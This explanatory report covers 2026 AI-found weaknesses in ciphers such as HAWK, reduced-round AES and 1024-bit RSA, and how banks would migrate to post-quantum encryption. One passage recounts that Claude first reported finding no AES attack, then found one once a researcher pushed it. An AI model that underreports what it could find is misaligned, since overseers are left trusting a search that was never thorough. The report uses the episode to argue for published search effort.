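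The second result concerned AES, which banks use everywhere. The version with a 128-bit key has ten rounds, and cryptographers test its safety margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Mythos made the best attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. The attacker would still have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing with the same key, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second. The attack does not extend to eight rounds, and banks use all ten, or fourteen with a 256-bit key.

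Anthropic also described early results on other shortened ciphers. One is an attack that recovers the key from 13 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds was far from practical. But the full cipher has 24 rounds, and the new attack does not work on it.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, judged the two main results "very different in quality" on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026). The HAWK attack is easier to check because anyone can run it and see whether it produces a key. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the AES attack, which nobody can run, was correct.

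Mythos had earlier found programming mistakes, the category that includes Heartbleed, in several of the major cryptographic libraries that other software relies on. For a bank, that finding probably mattered more than either of the later results.

### September and November: RSA

The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits with its Devin agent. Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude on 19 September. The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics processors, and much of the computing was done on machines that would otherwise have been idle. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) notes that the second record came from coordinating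 computing capacity and involved no new algorithm.

Both numbers were public challenges, so factoring them exposed nobody's data. The records still matter to anyone with old keys because they show what an attacker can now do with ordinary data-centre hardware and an AI agent that writes the code. Weis concluded that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of GPUs.

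In early November Google DeepMind reported two more weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA. Its AI agents had found them within weeks, guided by human experts. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, one reduces the computation needed to forge signatures and the other reduces the computation needed to factor keys. The factoring method is for attackers who want to break many keys at once. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

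Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that computing costs fell by a factor of 3.5, but that a single forgery still takes four billion requests. A device answering a thousand requests a second would need about 46 days to answer them all. A bank that limits or monitors how often its equipment is used would have a good chance of noticing.

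### Why 1024 bits says little about 2048

A 2048-bit key is twice as long as a 1024-bit key, but factoring it takes about a billion times as much work. The standard formula for the best published method gives these rough figures, taking the 30 GPU-years that Weis's run needed as the starting point:

| Key length | Approximate work | Time with 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 30 GPU-years | About a day |
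| 1024 bits | 900 GPU-years | About a month |
| 2048 bits | A trillion GPU-years | 100 million years |

The times assume that the work divides evenly among the machines. This is optimistic because one stage of the calculation is hard to split up. A 3.5-fold saving matters to someone attacking a 1024-bit key, but if the same saving applied at 2048 bits, the last figure in the table would still be almost 30 million years.

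So an attacker cannot go from breaking 1024-bit keys to breaking 2048-bit keys by buying more hardware or writing better code. They would need a method whose computation grows much more slowly with key length, and nobody has published one.

In late November a rumour spread that AI could now factor large numbers quickly. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) identifies six AI-generated papers from Google Research as a likely source. The papers concerned the number field sieve, the best published factoring method and the basis of the formula above. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger, pointed out that they only proved how long the existing method takes, which earlier estimates had based on unproven assumptions. The papers did not make factoring any faster, and the recommended key lengths stayed the same.

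The rumour persisted, and on 30 November Germany's federal cyber security agency said it was "intensively reviewing" claims that someone had broken RSA-2048, according to *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026). According to the article's headline, the agency warned that RSA "may have been cracked". The agency's job is to look into such claims, so it would do so whether or not it believed them.

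### Where might a bank still have short keys?

Public websites are unlikely to use 1024-bit RSA keys. Certificate authorities had to stop supporting them by the end of 2013, and browsers reject them, so a customer who connects to her bank through an up-to-date browser is not relying on a key of that length.

Equipment that the public never connects to directly is harder to replace. Cash machines and card terminals can stay in service for a decade or more, and some check software updates with a built-in key that the owner cannot lengthen. Banks keep their most valuable keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant boxes that sign and decrypt without releasing the key. A modern module can handle long keys, but a bank may have kept a short one because an older machine that communicates with the module accepts nothing else. Private certificates for internal systems may also use short keys,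 since no browser maker forces a bank to renew them.

The payment card industry has favoured short RSA keys because card chips have little computing power and the customer is waiting at the till. EMV, the common standard for chip cards, limits keys to 1984 bits, and keys on individual cards have often been much shorter. Breaking one would mainly help a forger with payments that a terminal approves offline, for example on an aircraft or at some station gates, and these are usually small. When a terminal contacts the bank, the bank checks a code that the card computes with a secret key it shares with the bank, and factoring does not reveal that key.

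A bank's old keys can also expose past traffic after the bank has stopped using them. Older connections often used RSA to encrypt and send the session key. If somebody recorded that traffic and now factors the bank's old 1024-bit key, they can read every recorded session that relied on it.

Outsiders can't easily tell how many such keys remain, but a bank should be able to find out from its own inventory. Replacing a 1024-bit key is worthwhile whatever happens to post-quantum cryptography. Where the equipment allows it, moving to 2048-bit RSA would stop all the RSA attacks published so far.

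### The four lattice papers

Anthropic's papers of 30 November are the published results most relevant to the systems banks are about to install. One describes a quantum attack on module lattices, the structure behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the other three support the security of lattice methods. Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice system with an ordinary computer.

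CIRG's members used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it would need. Against the smallest versions of the two standards, it needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, while the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Attacks that were already known need much less computation, and they are also far from practical.

An attack can be an important discovery and still be slower than older ones at the sizes used in practice. This happens when its advantage is asymptotic, meaning that its work grows more slowly as the problem gets bigger. Suppose an old method takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size *n*, and a new one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × *n*. At size 2000 the new method is far faster, but at size 256 it takes 2¹⁰⁰⁸ steps and the old one takes only 2²⁵⁶. These formulas are invented, but 256 is the relevant size in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Their stronger versions keep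 that size fixed and add more components instead, so they never get closer to the sizes where the new attack does best.

The NCSC said on 1 December that the attack was not a practical threat because it would need resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer", as quoted by Woollacott. NIST (2026) also assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

CIRG agreed about the present but was more cautious about the future. It thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, and said the key question was whether these would make the standards themselves easier to break. The NCSC's remark about future computers, taken literally, covers only the published attack, and a better one might need a smaller computer.

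*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports an estimate by Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic. Much of that protection comes from ML-KEM, though web browsers generally use hybrids that would survive a break of ML-KEM alone. In the same briefing, Whitehouse said the undisclosed discovery was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research and did affect algorithms in use. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and said people should not worry about the security of their bank accounts.

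### When does an attack become usable?

Cryptographers call a method weakened when someone finds an attack that takes less work than the designers intended. A bank needs to know whether a thief could afford to carry it out. The $100,000 that Anthropic spent on each July result does not answer this, because it is the price of discovering the attack. Discovery is a one-off cost, and afterwards anyone can read the paper. The cost of running the attack is what protects the victim:

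| Target | What an attacker needs | Do banks use the target? |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | A few hours on one server | No |
| AES-128 with 7 of its 10 rounds | 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages | Only with all its rounds |
| 1024-bit RSA, factoring | Roughly 900 GPU-years | Possibly, in old equipment |
| 1024-bit RSA, forging one signature | Four billion requests | Possibly, in old equipment |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA, smallest versions | A quantum computer and far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations | Yes, and increasingly |

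Only the RSA attacks have a target that a bank might own and a cost that somebody could pay. At a few dollars an hour for each GPU, 900 GPU-years would cost tens of millions of dollars. A government might spend that to attack a key that protects software updates for thousands of machines, but a criminal would find it much cheaper to trick a bank employee.

However, estimates of the computing resources needed for an attack can fall. According to Physics World, the estimated size of a quantum computer that could break RSA-2048 fell from tens of millions of qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) several years ago to a million, then to 100,000 by February 2026, and most recently to 10,000. Nobody has built such a machine, but a bank that dismissed the threat because of the first estimate would have relied on a number that has since fallen more than a thousandfold.

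The lattice attack is much further from being practical. A thousandfold reduction would bring the work required from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ down to about 2⁹⁹⁰, and even ninety such reductions would leave it at 2¹⁰⁰, which is still out of reach. Steady engineering will not close that gap, but another mathematical idea might, and AI models have become good at finding such ideas. Anthropic wrote in July that within a year language models had gone from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed.

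### Do the other AI proofs make factoring easier?

In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The proof does not help anyone factor a number. People understandably connected it with RSA because the hypothesis describes how prime numbers are distributed and RSA is built from primes. But most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and anyone whose factoring method depended on it could have assumed it was true and run the program. If the method worked, it would have produced the factors without a proof.

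Eisele also mentions Claude's proof from that month that two classes of problem, VP and VNP, are different. This problem resembles P versus NP but concerns calculations made only of additions and multiplications. The proof means that some formulas have no short method of calculation. It does not help an attacker break RSA, and it does not show that factoring is hard.

A footnote to CIRG's assessment gives a better reason for concern. OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain search problems cannot be solved much faster than by brute force. Researchers have already used the refutation to build slightly faster attacks on structured lattices, and these attacks run on ordinary computers. Cook's reassurance was that AI had been proving what mathematicians already believed, but this result disproved something they believed. The refutation does little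 to speed up factoring, because the running time of the number field sieve already grows far more slowly than that of the methods the conjecture was about.

None of these theorems provides a way to factor a 2048-bit number. They do show that AI can settle questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades, and whether a fast factoring method exists is such a question. The attack on HAWK is better evidence on this point than the Riemann hypothesis result, because it targeted an actual cryptographic scheme. But HAWK had been under review for only a few years, while RSA has been studied for almost fifty.

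### Could AI show that the encryption is safe?

AI's skill at cryptanalysis could also make encryption more trustworthy. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, Green argues that there could hardly be a better time for AI to gain this skill, since the world is now choosing replacements for RSA and elliptic curves. The methods that survive AI attacks would deserve more confidence than any in use today, unless AI undermines all the hard problems that encryption relies on or no secure public-key method exists. HAWK's withdrawal before anyone had installed it fits his argument.

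Anthropic's papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices, which are less efficient than the lattices used in ML-KEM and lack their extra regularity. CIRG regards this and the absence of any new attack as meaningful evidence that mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices would resist a quantum computer.

An outright proof that factoring is hard would be a much greater achievement, but it might not show that banks' RSA keys are secure. It could show that some large numbers are hard to factor without showing that the numbers in RSA keys are among them. It could also be asymptotic, like the lattice attack, and show that factoring becomes infeasible for long enough keys without showing that 2048 bits is long enough. And it would have to cover quantum computers separately, since Shor's method already shows that factoring is easy for them.

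Until there is a proof, trust in RSA and AES rests on a record of failed attacks, and AI could add to that record. But a model's failure is informative only if the model searched thoroughly. In its first runs on AES, Claude reported that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". The researcher told it to keep looking for something original, and within days it found the seven-round attack. If Anthropic had stopped after the first runs, it could have reported in good faith that AES had resisted its best model. CIRG has asked the AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems held up and how much effort they spent on each.

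## How would a bank replace its encryption, and what are the risks of hurrying?

A bank would replace its encryption in stages, over several years. It would find where it uses public-key cryptography, rank those uses, get updated products from its suppliers, run the old and new methods together, test them with other banks, then switch over and retire the old keys. Its speed would depend largely on suppliers and other banks, so even a rich bank cannot finish alone. Hurrying could cause outages, put poorly tested software into payment systems, or commit a bank to new methods that AI later weakens. But some of the work is quick and fairly safe, including better protection for the bank's website.

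### Making the list

Few large banks are likely to know every place where they use public-key cryptography. A programmer's choice of software library can determine which method a system uses, and this may go unnoticed for twenty years. Staff can find many of these uses by recording which methods the bank's computers agree on when they connect, searching program code for calls to cryptographic libraries, and asking suppliers. Each of these approaches leaves gaps. Network monitoring misses a back-up system that connects once a year, and a code search misses purchased software whose source code the bank cannot read.

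For each use of encryption, the list needs to show the method and key length, what it protects and for how long, and who can change it. Europol's *Prioritising post-quantum cryptography migration activities in financial services* (2026), a guide by experts from banks, insurers and other institutions, recommends organising the list by business use. A manager can judge the importance of "card payments" much more easily than the importance of a numbered server.

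The search also turns up practices that will slow the later stages. One is writing keys and encryption settings directly into a program, so that any change means editing and retesting the code. Another is managing certificates by hand. In December 2018, customers of the British mobile network O2 lost their data service for most of a day because a certificate had expired in software from Ericsson. A bank that migrates has to replace nearly all its certificates, which gives it many chances to make the same mistake.

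### Which systems go first?

Europol's method gives each use of encryption two scores. The risk score averages three ratings from 1 to 3, for how long the protection must last, how easily an attacker can reach the data, and how much harm a break would do. The migration time score averages three more, for whether a replacement is available, how much work it takes to install, and how far the bank depends on others. The bank rounds each average to a whole number and looks up the pair in a grid, which gives a priority of high, medium or low.

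With card terminals in shops, for example, the risk is that someone who worked out the private key of a card issuer or payment network could make fake cards that the terminals would accept offline. Cards stay valid for several years, so the first rating is 3. Anyone can get hold of a card or a terminal, so exposure is also 3. Harm is only 1, because most card payments are online and a bank could force some of the others online too. The average is 7 ÷ 3, or 2.33, which rounds to 2.

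All three migration-time ratings are 3. When Europol published its guide, EMVCo, which maintains the chip-card standard, had announced no plan to add post-quantum methods. Shops normally replace their terminals every five to seven years, and card networks, payment companies and manufacturers would all have to agree on the change. Europol's grid gives high priority to a medium risk with a long migration.

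The guide also scores public websites, where the danger is that somebody records customers' data now and reads it later.

| Europol's rating | Card terminals, offline payments | Public websites, customer data |
|---|---|---|
| How long protection must last | 3 | 3 |
| Exposure | 3 | 2 |
| Harm | 1 | 2 |
| **Risk score** | **2** | **2** |
| Availability of a replacement | 3 | 1 |
| Work and cost | 3 | 1 |
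| Dependence on others | 3 | 1 |
| **Migration time score** | **3** | **1** |
| **Priority** | **High** | **Medium** |

The terminals' high priority means that planning for them must start early, even though a bank can do little about them now and can already fix its website. A bank that asks for suitable hardware in its next order avoids having to scrap terminals halfway through their lives. The website needs less planning, and Europol treats it as the first practical chance to use post-quantum methods in a live service.

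The ratings depend on judgement, and rounding can magnify a small disagreement. Europol rated the website's exposure at 2 because only a determined adversary would intercept and store so much traffic. The NSA has since said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information. If a bank raised the exposure rating to 3, the average would be 2.67, which would round up to a risk score of 3 and make the website a high priority.

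Averaging the ratings can also hide the worst danger. For example, the signatures on large payments between banks protect instructions that matter for a few days (1) and travel over a closed network (2), but a failure could stop payments altogether (3). Their average rating is 2, the same as for a shop's card terminal. A bank preparing for a sudden break should therefore look at the harm rating separately.

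### Waiting for suppliers

Getting the upgrades often takes the longest. A bank buys much of its software and nearly all its security hardware, and its suppliers have suppliers of their own. The maker of a payment program may be waiting for a new hardware security module, whose manufacturer is waiting for a laboratory to certify it, which can take more than a year.

Some systems need another upgrade before a bank can replace their encryption. Auer and colleagues point out that TLS 1.2, an older but still common version of TLS, cannot use post-quantum methods. A bank has to move connections that use TLS 1.2 to TLS 1.3 first.

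The new methods also use larger keys and signatures. An elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes long, while an ML-DSA signature of similar strength is 2,420 bytes. The public key grows from 32 bytes to 1,312. A laptop can handle the larger sizes easily, but a message format or database that allows only 64 bytes for a signature has no room for the new one, so the supplier may have to redesign the product.

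### Project Leap

Once the upgrades arrive, a bank runs the old and new methods together and tests them with the institutions it deals with. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, has tried this in two experiments called Project Leap.

BIS's *Quantum-proofing the financial system* describes the first, in which the central banks of France and Germany opened an encrypted tunnel between their computers and sent payment messages through it. They used hybrids of older and post-quantum methods and ran at least 100 tests on each combination. Opening the tunnel took longer than with the older methods alone, but sending data took the same time because AES encrypts the data either way. A central bank would open such a tunnel only once or twice a business day, so the delay would hardly matter.

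The second experiment was harder because it used a test version of T2, a real payment system that settles large payments in euros. BIS's *Project Leap* (2025) reports that the central banks of France, Germany and Italy worked with Swift and Nexi-Colt, two companies that carry T2's messages. A T2 message normally has an RSA signature in its header, and the network company adds another to the outer envelope. The team replaced the header signature with an earlier version of ML-DSA and left the envelope signature unchanged.

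T2 could not accept one signature method in the header and another on the envelope, so the team built a second program to check the new signatures and connected it alongside the old one. The central banks then sent single transfers, and then a batch of 50. The system accepted the valid signatures and rejected those made with the wrong key. Each participant had installed a different cryptographic library, but the team found it surprisingly easy to make the messages compatible.

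Checking a signature took 209.9 milliseconds on average with the new method and 28.1 with RSA. BIS describes the difference as at least an order of magnitude, although the new method's average is only about 7.5 times RSA's. Nobody would notice the extra fifth of a second on one large transfer, but a program that checked messages one at a time could handle about 36 a second with RSA and fewer than five with the new method. A busy system would therefore need more computing power.

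BIS attributes the gap to the more complex mathematics. That may not be the main cause, since an ordinary processor can do either check in well under a millisecond when running the algorithm alone. Much of the measured time probably came from the surrounding software, and engineers may be able to reduce that time.

The team also avoided some of the most difficult parts of a live change. It kept private keys in ordinary files instead of hardware security modules, tested only incoming messages and did not use normal certificates. The transfers did not reach settlement because T2 had no certificate on record for the new keys. The new software also needed a different version of Java from the one T2 was running, so the team had to find a temporary workaround. A bank should expect many small incompatibilities like this one.

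### Switching over and retiring the old keys

A cautious bank uses the new encryption method by default but keeps the old one available. It starts with a few connections, watches for failures and can switch back if payments stop. Once its records show that nobody still needs the old method, the bank turns it off.

The slowest member of a shared payment network determines when the network can stop using its old encryption. Auer and colleagues write that everyone who uses an old protocol has to approve the date for ending it, or the system must remain compatible with those who have not switched. A bank can finish replacing the encryption in its internal systems and still have to accept RSA from a foreign partner.

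When the bank retires its old encryption, it should cancel the old certificates, but it may still need old public keys to check signatures on existing contracts. If it destroys a private key too early, it could lose access to its own encrypted archives. It has to find those archives, encrypt them again and test that it can read them before it deletes anything.

Earlier replacements have taken a long time. SHA-2, the successor to the flawed SHA-1, has been available since 2002, but the phase-out of SHA-1 runs until the end of 2030. NIST plans to discourage the use of RSA after 2030 and disallow it after 2035.

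### Making the next change easier

A bank can make later replacements easier through cryptographic agility. If a program is written to sign every payment with 2048-bit RSA, someone has to rewrite it to change the method. In a more agile design, the program requests a signature from a shared service, which looks up the approved method in a settings file. The bank can then change the method for hundreds of programs by editing one entry. Each message also needs a label that identifies its signature method and enough room for a longer signature.

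In the first Leap experiment, the tunnel software accepted any of the new key exchange methods, and the team found it quick and easy to switch between them, though signatures needed extra configuration. In the second, the program that checked T2's signatures could handle only one method at a time, so the team could not test old and new signatures together as it had hoped. BIS expects hardware security modules, firewalls and smart cards to be among the least flexible equipment.

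An attacker may try to trick two computers into using the weakest encryption method that both still accept, so an agile bank also has to remove old methods. A bank can measure its agility by changing the method in a test system and timing the change. It might find that the change takes nine months, which it could not learn from a written policy.

Several of Europol's recommendations for websites would make it easier for a bank to change its encryption, whichever method fails. The bank can automate the renewal of certificates, use the same TLS settings everywhere, and monitor which customers and partners still connect with old versions of TLS. It can do all of this without choosing a post-quantum signature or waiting for other banks.

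### Ten years of secrecy, five years of migration

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo who contributed to Europol's guide, devised a rule for judging whether a migration will finish in time. Let X be the number of years data must stay secret, Y the years the migration will take, and Z the years until someone can break the current encryption. If X + Y is greater than Z, some data will become readable while it is still sensitive.

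Suppose a bank's data must stay secret for ten years and moving to new encryption will take five. The bank sends the last data under the old encryption in year 5, and that data must stay secret until year 15. If the old encryption is broken in year 20, all the data sent under it will have stopped being sensitive at least five years earlier. If the bank were sure of that date, it could wait five years before starting.

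If the break comes in two years, the total is still 15 years, so the bank is 13 years short. Anyone who copies data that the bank sends today could read it in year 2, when it must stay secret for another eight years. From year 2 to year 5, an eavesdropper could read new traffic from unconverted systems almost as soon as the bank sends it.

A faster migration would fix only part of this. If the bank finished in two years, it would protect everything it sent after the break, but not what it had sent before. Even if migration took no time, X alone would be greater than Z. Anything an adversary had copied during the previous eight years would also still be sensitive when the break came, and the bank would have no control over those copies.

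For payment signatures, X is close to zero because nobody can forge a past payment, so the bank only needs to finish migrating before the break. If migration takes five years, the bank has 15 years to spare in the first case. In the second, criminals could forge signatures for three years on any system the bank had not converted, so a faster migration would help much more with signatures than with stolen records.

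The rule's weakness is that nobody knows Z. Half the experts in the 2024 survey expected a code-breaking quantum computer within 15 years, which equals X + Y in this example. A bank with these figures therefore had good reason to start before anyone mentioned AI. A mathematical discovery could sharply reduce Z without warning, so a bank that waits for a reliable estimate may get one only after the encryption has been broken.

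### The bill, and HSBC's response

Boston Consulting Group estimates that the upgrade will cost up to $25 billion worldwide and between $625 million and $1.2 billion for British banks, according to CFi.CN. The estimates probably can't be much more precise until banks have finished their lists.

Even with more money, banks cannot immediately find enough people who can do the work. For the first Leap experiment, BIS had to give a team of security experts special training because so few people had the right skills. If every bank hurries at once, they will compete for the same specialists. Butcher reports in *HSBC's entire team is focused on cybersecurity* that the Malaysian bank CIMB recently recruited one of HSBC's senior security people.

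HSBC reacted to the warnings more visibly than most. Its chief information officer, Stuart Riley, said the bank would postpone non-mandatory system changes and put all available technology staff on cyber defence until the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HSBC Puts Nonmandatory System Changes on Hold for Cybersecurity Push* (2026). He said no particular event or incident had prompted the decision.

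Other accounts made the order sound more drastic. CFi.CN wrote that HSBC had told all its technical staff to spend the rest of the year on cyber defence, and Butcher refers to a report that the order covered the entire technology workforce. The word "available" in the EconoTimes version matters because some staff still have to keep the cash machines and payment systems running.

The order also covers cyber defence in general, and HSBC has not said how much of the work will go into replacing encryption. In a few weeks a bank can install overdue security fixes, find old keys and improve an inventory, but a migration takes far longer. Many banks restrict system changes in late December anyway, so the pause may disrupt HSBC less than it would have in the spring. The pause could also make the security work safer, since engineers can trace a fault more easily when fewer things have changed at once.

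### The case for speed

Starting early gives a bank more time to be careful. If a bank waits until 2029 to look for its old keys, it will have to test everything in a rush, at the same time as all the other banks that waited. A bank that starts early can also influence what suppliers build, rather than having to take what is available.

Staying with the old methods is dangerous too. Anthropic and OpenAI have each confirmed weaknesses in cryptography now in use, and outsiders do not know how quickly someone could turn them into a practical attack. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, Vladi Sassone, a cyber security professor at the University of Southampton, saw "no need to panic" because, as he understood it, the weaknesses have no practical use at present. He still called this a watershed moment and supported a faster transition because AI keeps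 getting better at finding attacks.

Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, told the Science Media Centre that outsiders could not tell what had prompted the warnings. It might be a new attack that runs on ordinary computers, a better algorithm for quantum computers, or a better way to correct quantum computers' errors. Moving to post-quantum methods would make sense in each case. He inferred from the tone of the official statements that the people with full information still considered those methods robust.

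It would be very odd for the companies to sign a statement urging everyone to adopt ML-KEM if they had privately found a practical attack on it, so their signatures are reasonable evidence that they have not found one so far. But they cannot know whether next year's models could be used to find one.

### The case against haste

A bank that makes a mistake while replacing its encryption could stop its own payments, even without an attack. A small error in a signature system can have a large effect because the recipient either accepts a signature or rejects it. If a bank installs the wrong certificate, every payment that depends on it may fail at once.

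The British bank TSB's failed move to a new computer system in April 2018 is the obvious warning. The bank did not return to normal until December, and it put that year's costs from the failure at £330 million (about $440 million at the time), around 70% of Boston Consulting Group's lower estimate for upgrading every British bank. Replacing encryption is a smaller change than moving a whole bank to a new platform, and a bank can do it gradually. It loses that advantage if it tries to do most of the work at once to meet a deadline.

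New software can also fail in ways that laboratory tests miss. When Google made hybrid key exchange the default in its Chrome browser in 2024, some connections failed because the browser's opening message had become too long for a single network packet, and some servers and security devices could not handle a second one. The fault was in old equipment that had worked for years, so testing Chrome alone would not have found it.

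Other mistakes are harder to notice because the software appears to work. In late 2023 researchers found that several programs using Kyber, the method that became ML-KEM, leaked information about private keys through tiny differences in how long they took to run. The mathematics was sound, and the programmers corrected the code, but a bank that had hurried to install one of those programs would still have had to replace it.

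The most difficult objection is that banks would replace every old method with new ones that are closely related to each other. The AI attacks on HAWK and module lattices do not endanger the new standards today, but they are a reason to worry about this. If someone later found a practical attack on module lattices, a bank that had just finished migrating would have to start again.

### Would hybrids make speed safer?

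A hybrid key exchange is the best available protection against the risk that the mathematics behind one method will be broken. The two computers carry out an elliptic-curve exchange and an ML-KEM exchange, then combine the two secrets to make the AES key, so an attacker needs both. Including the older elliptic-curve method adds only 32 bytes to the 1,184 bytes of the ML-KEM public key.

The benefit of combining elliptic-curve cryptography with ML-KEM depends on how likely the two are to fail together. If each had a 10% chance of failing in the next decade and the failures were unrelated, the chance of losing both would be 1%. But the failures may well be related, because the same AI models are being used to look for attacks on both. A large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve half, leaving only ML-KEM to protect the session.

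A bank with especially sensitive links could pair the old method with a more conservative new one, such as FrodoKEM, which uses lattices without the extra regularity that made the recent attack possible. FrodoKEM was slower than Kyber in the first Leap experiment, but a delay of a few seconds matters little for a tunnel that a central bank opens once or twice a day. NIST did not select FrodoKEM as a standard, so products that support it might be harder to find.

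Hybrids are easiest to adopt on websites, because most browsers are ready for them. According to Europol, five of the world's ten most popular websites support the combination of elliptic curves and ML-KEM. The latest versions of most major cryptographic libraries turn it on by default. Europol still recommends that a bank first try it on a website that is typical but not critical. If that works, the bank can move quickly to protect its customers' traffic without losing its existing security.

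Signatures are much harder. T2's checking program accepts only one method in the header, and BIS concluded that hybrid signatures would require substantial changes to the system. An operator in a hurry would have to either replace RSA with ML-DSA alone, which means relying entirely on the newer mathematics, or first rebuild the part of the system that checks every payment, which takes time. Hybrids also don't prevent outages.

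A bank can therefore move quickly on website key exchange, where the software is mature and a failed connection can usually fall back to the old method. It should start work on interbank signatures just as soon, but switch them over only after the other banks have tested the change and everyone knows how to reverse it. If a practical attack on RSA signatures appeared, a bank might switch sooner and risk some outages to prevent forged payments.

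### Will banks finish on time?

The UK's existing timetable, which sets a target of January 2031 for the most important work, may already be too ambitious for many banks. One of the few public measures of progress is the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's new index of preparedness. Hong Kong's banking sector scored 2.3 out of 10 on it in July, according to *Hong Kong banks just starting to prepare for quantum threats* (Ye, 2026). The regulator wants the sector to be fully prepared by 2030.

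That score predates the warnings of November and December, which may have persuaded some boards to spend more. It also covers a different market, although HSBC and Standard Chartered, both based in London, are among Hong Kong's largest banks. Still, a sector at such an early stage in the summer of 2026 has a lot of work to do in about four years, and much of it depends on products that suppliers have not yet delivered.

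If banks are late in replacing their encryption, the harm will depend on which systems they leave until last. A bank that has not upgraded its card terminals can require more payments to be approved online, though this would inconvenience customers in places with a poor connection. There is no comparable fallback for the signatures on payments to other banks, because staff could confirm only a small fraction of those payments by telephone.
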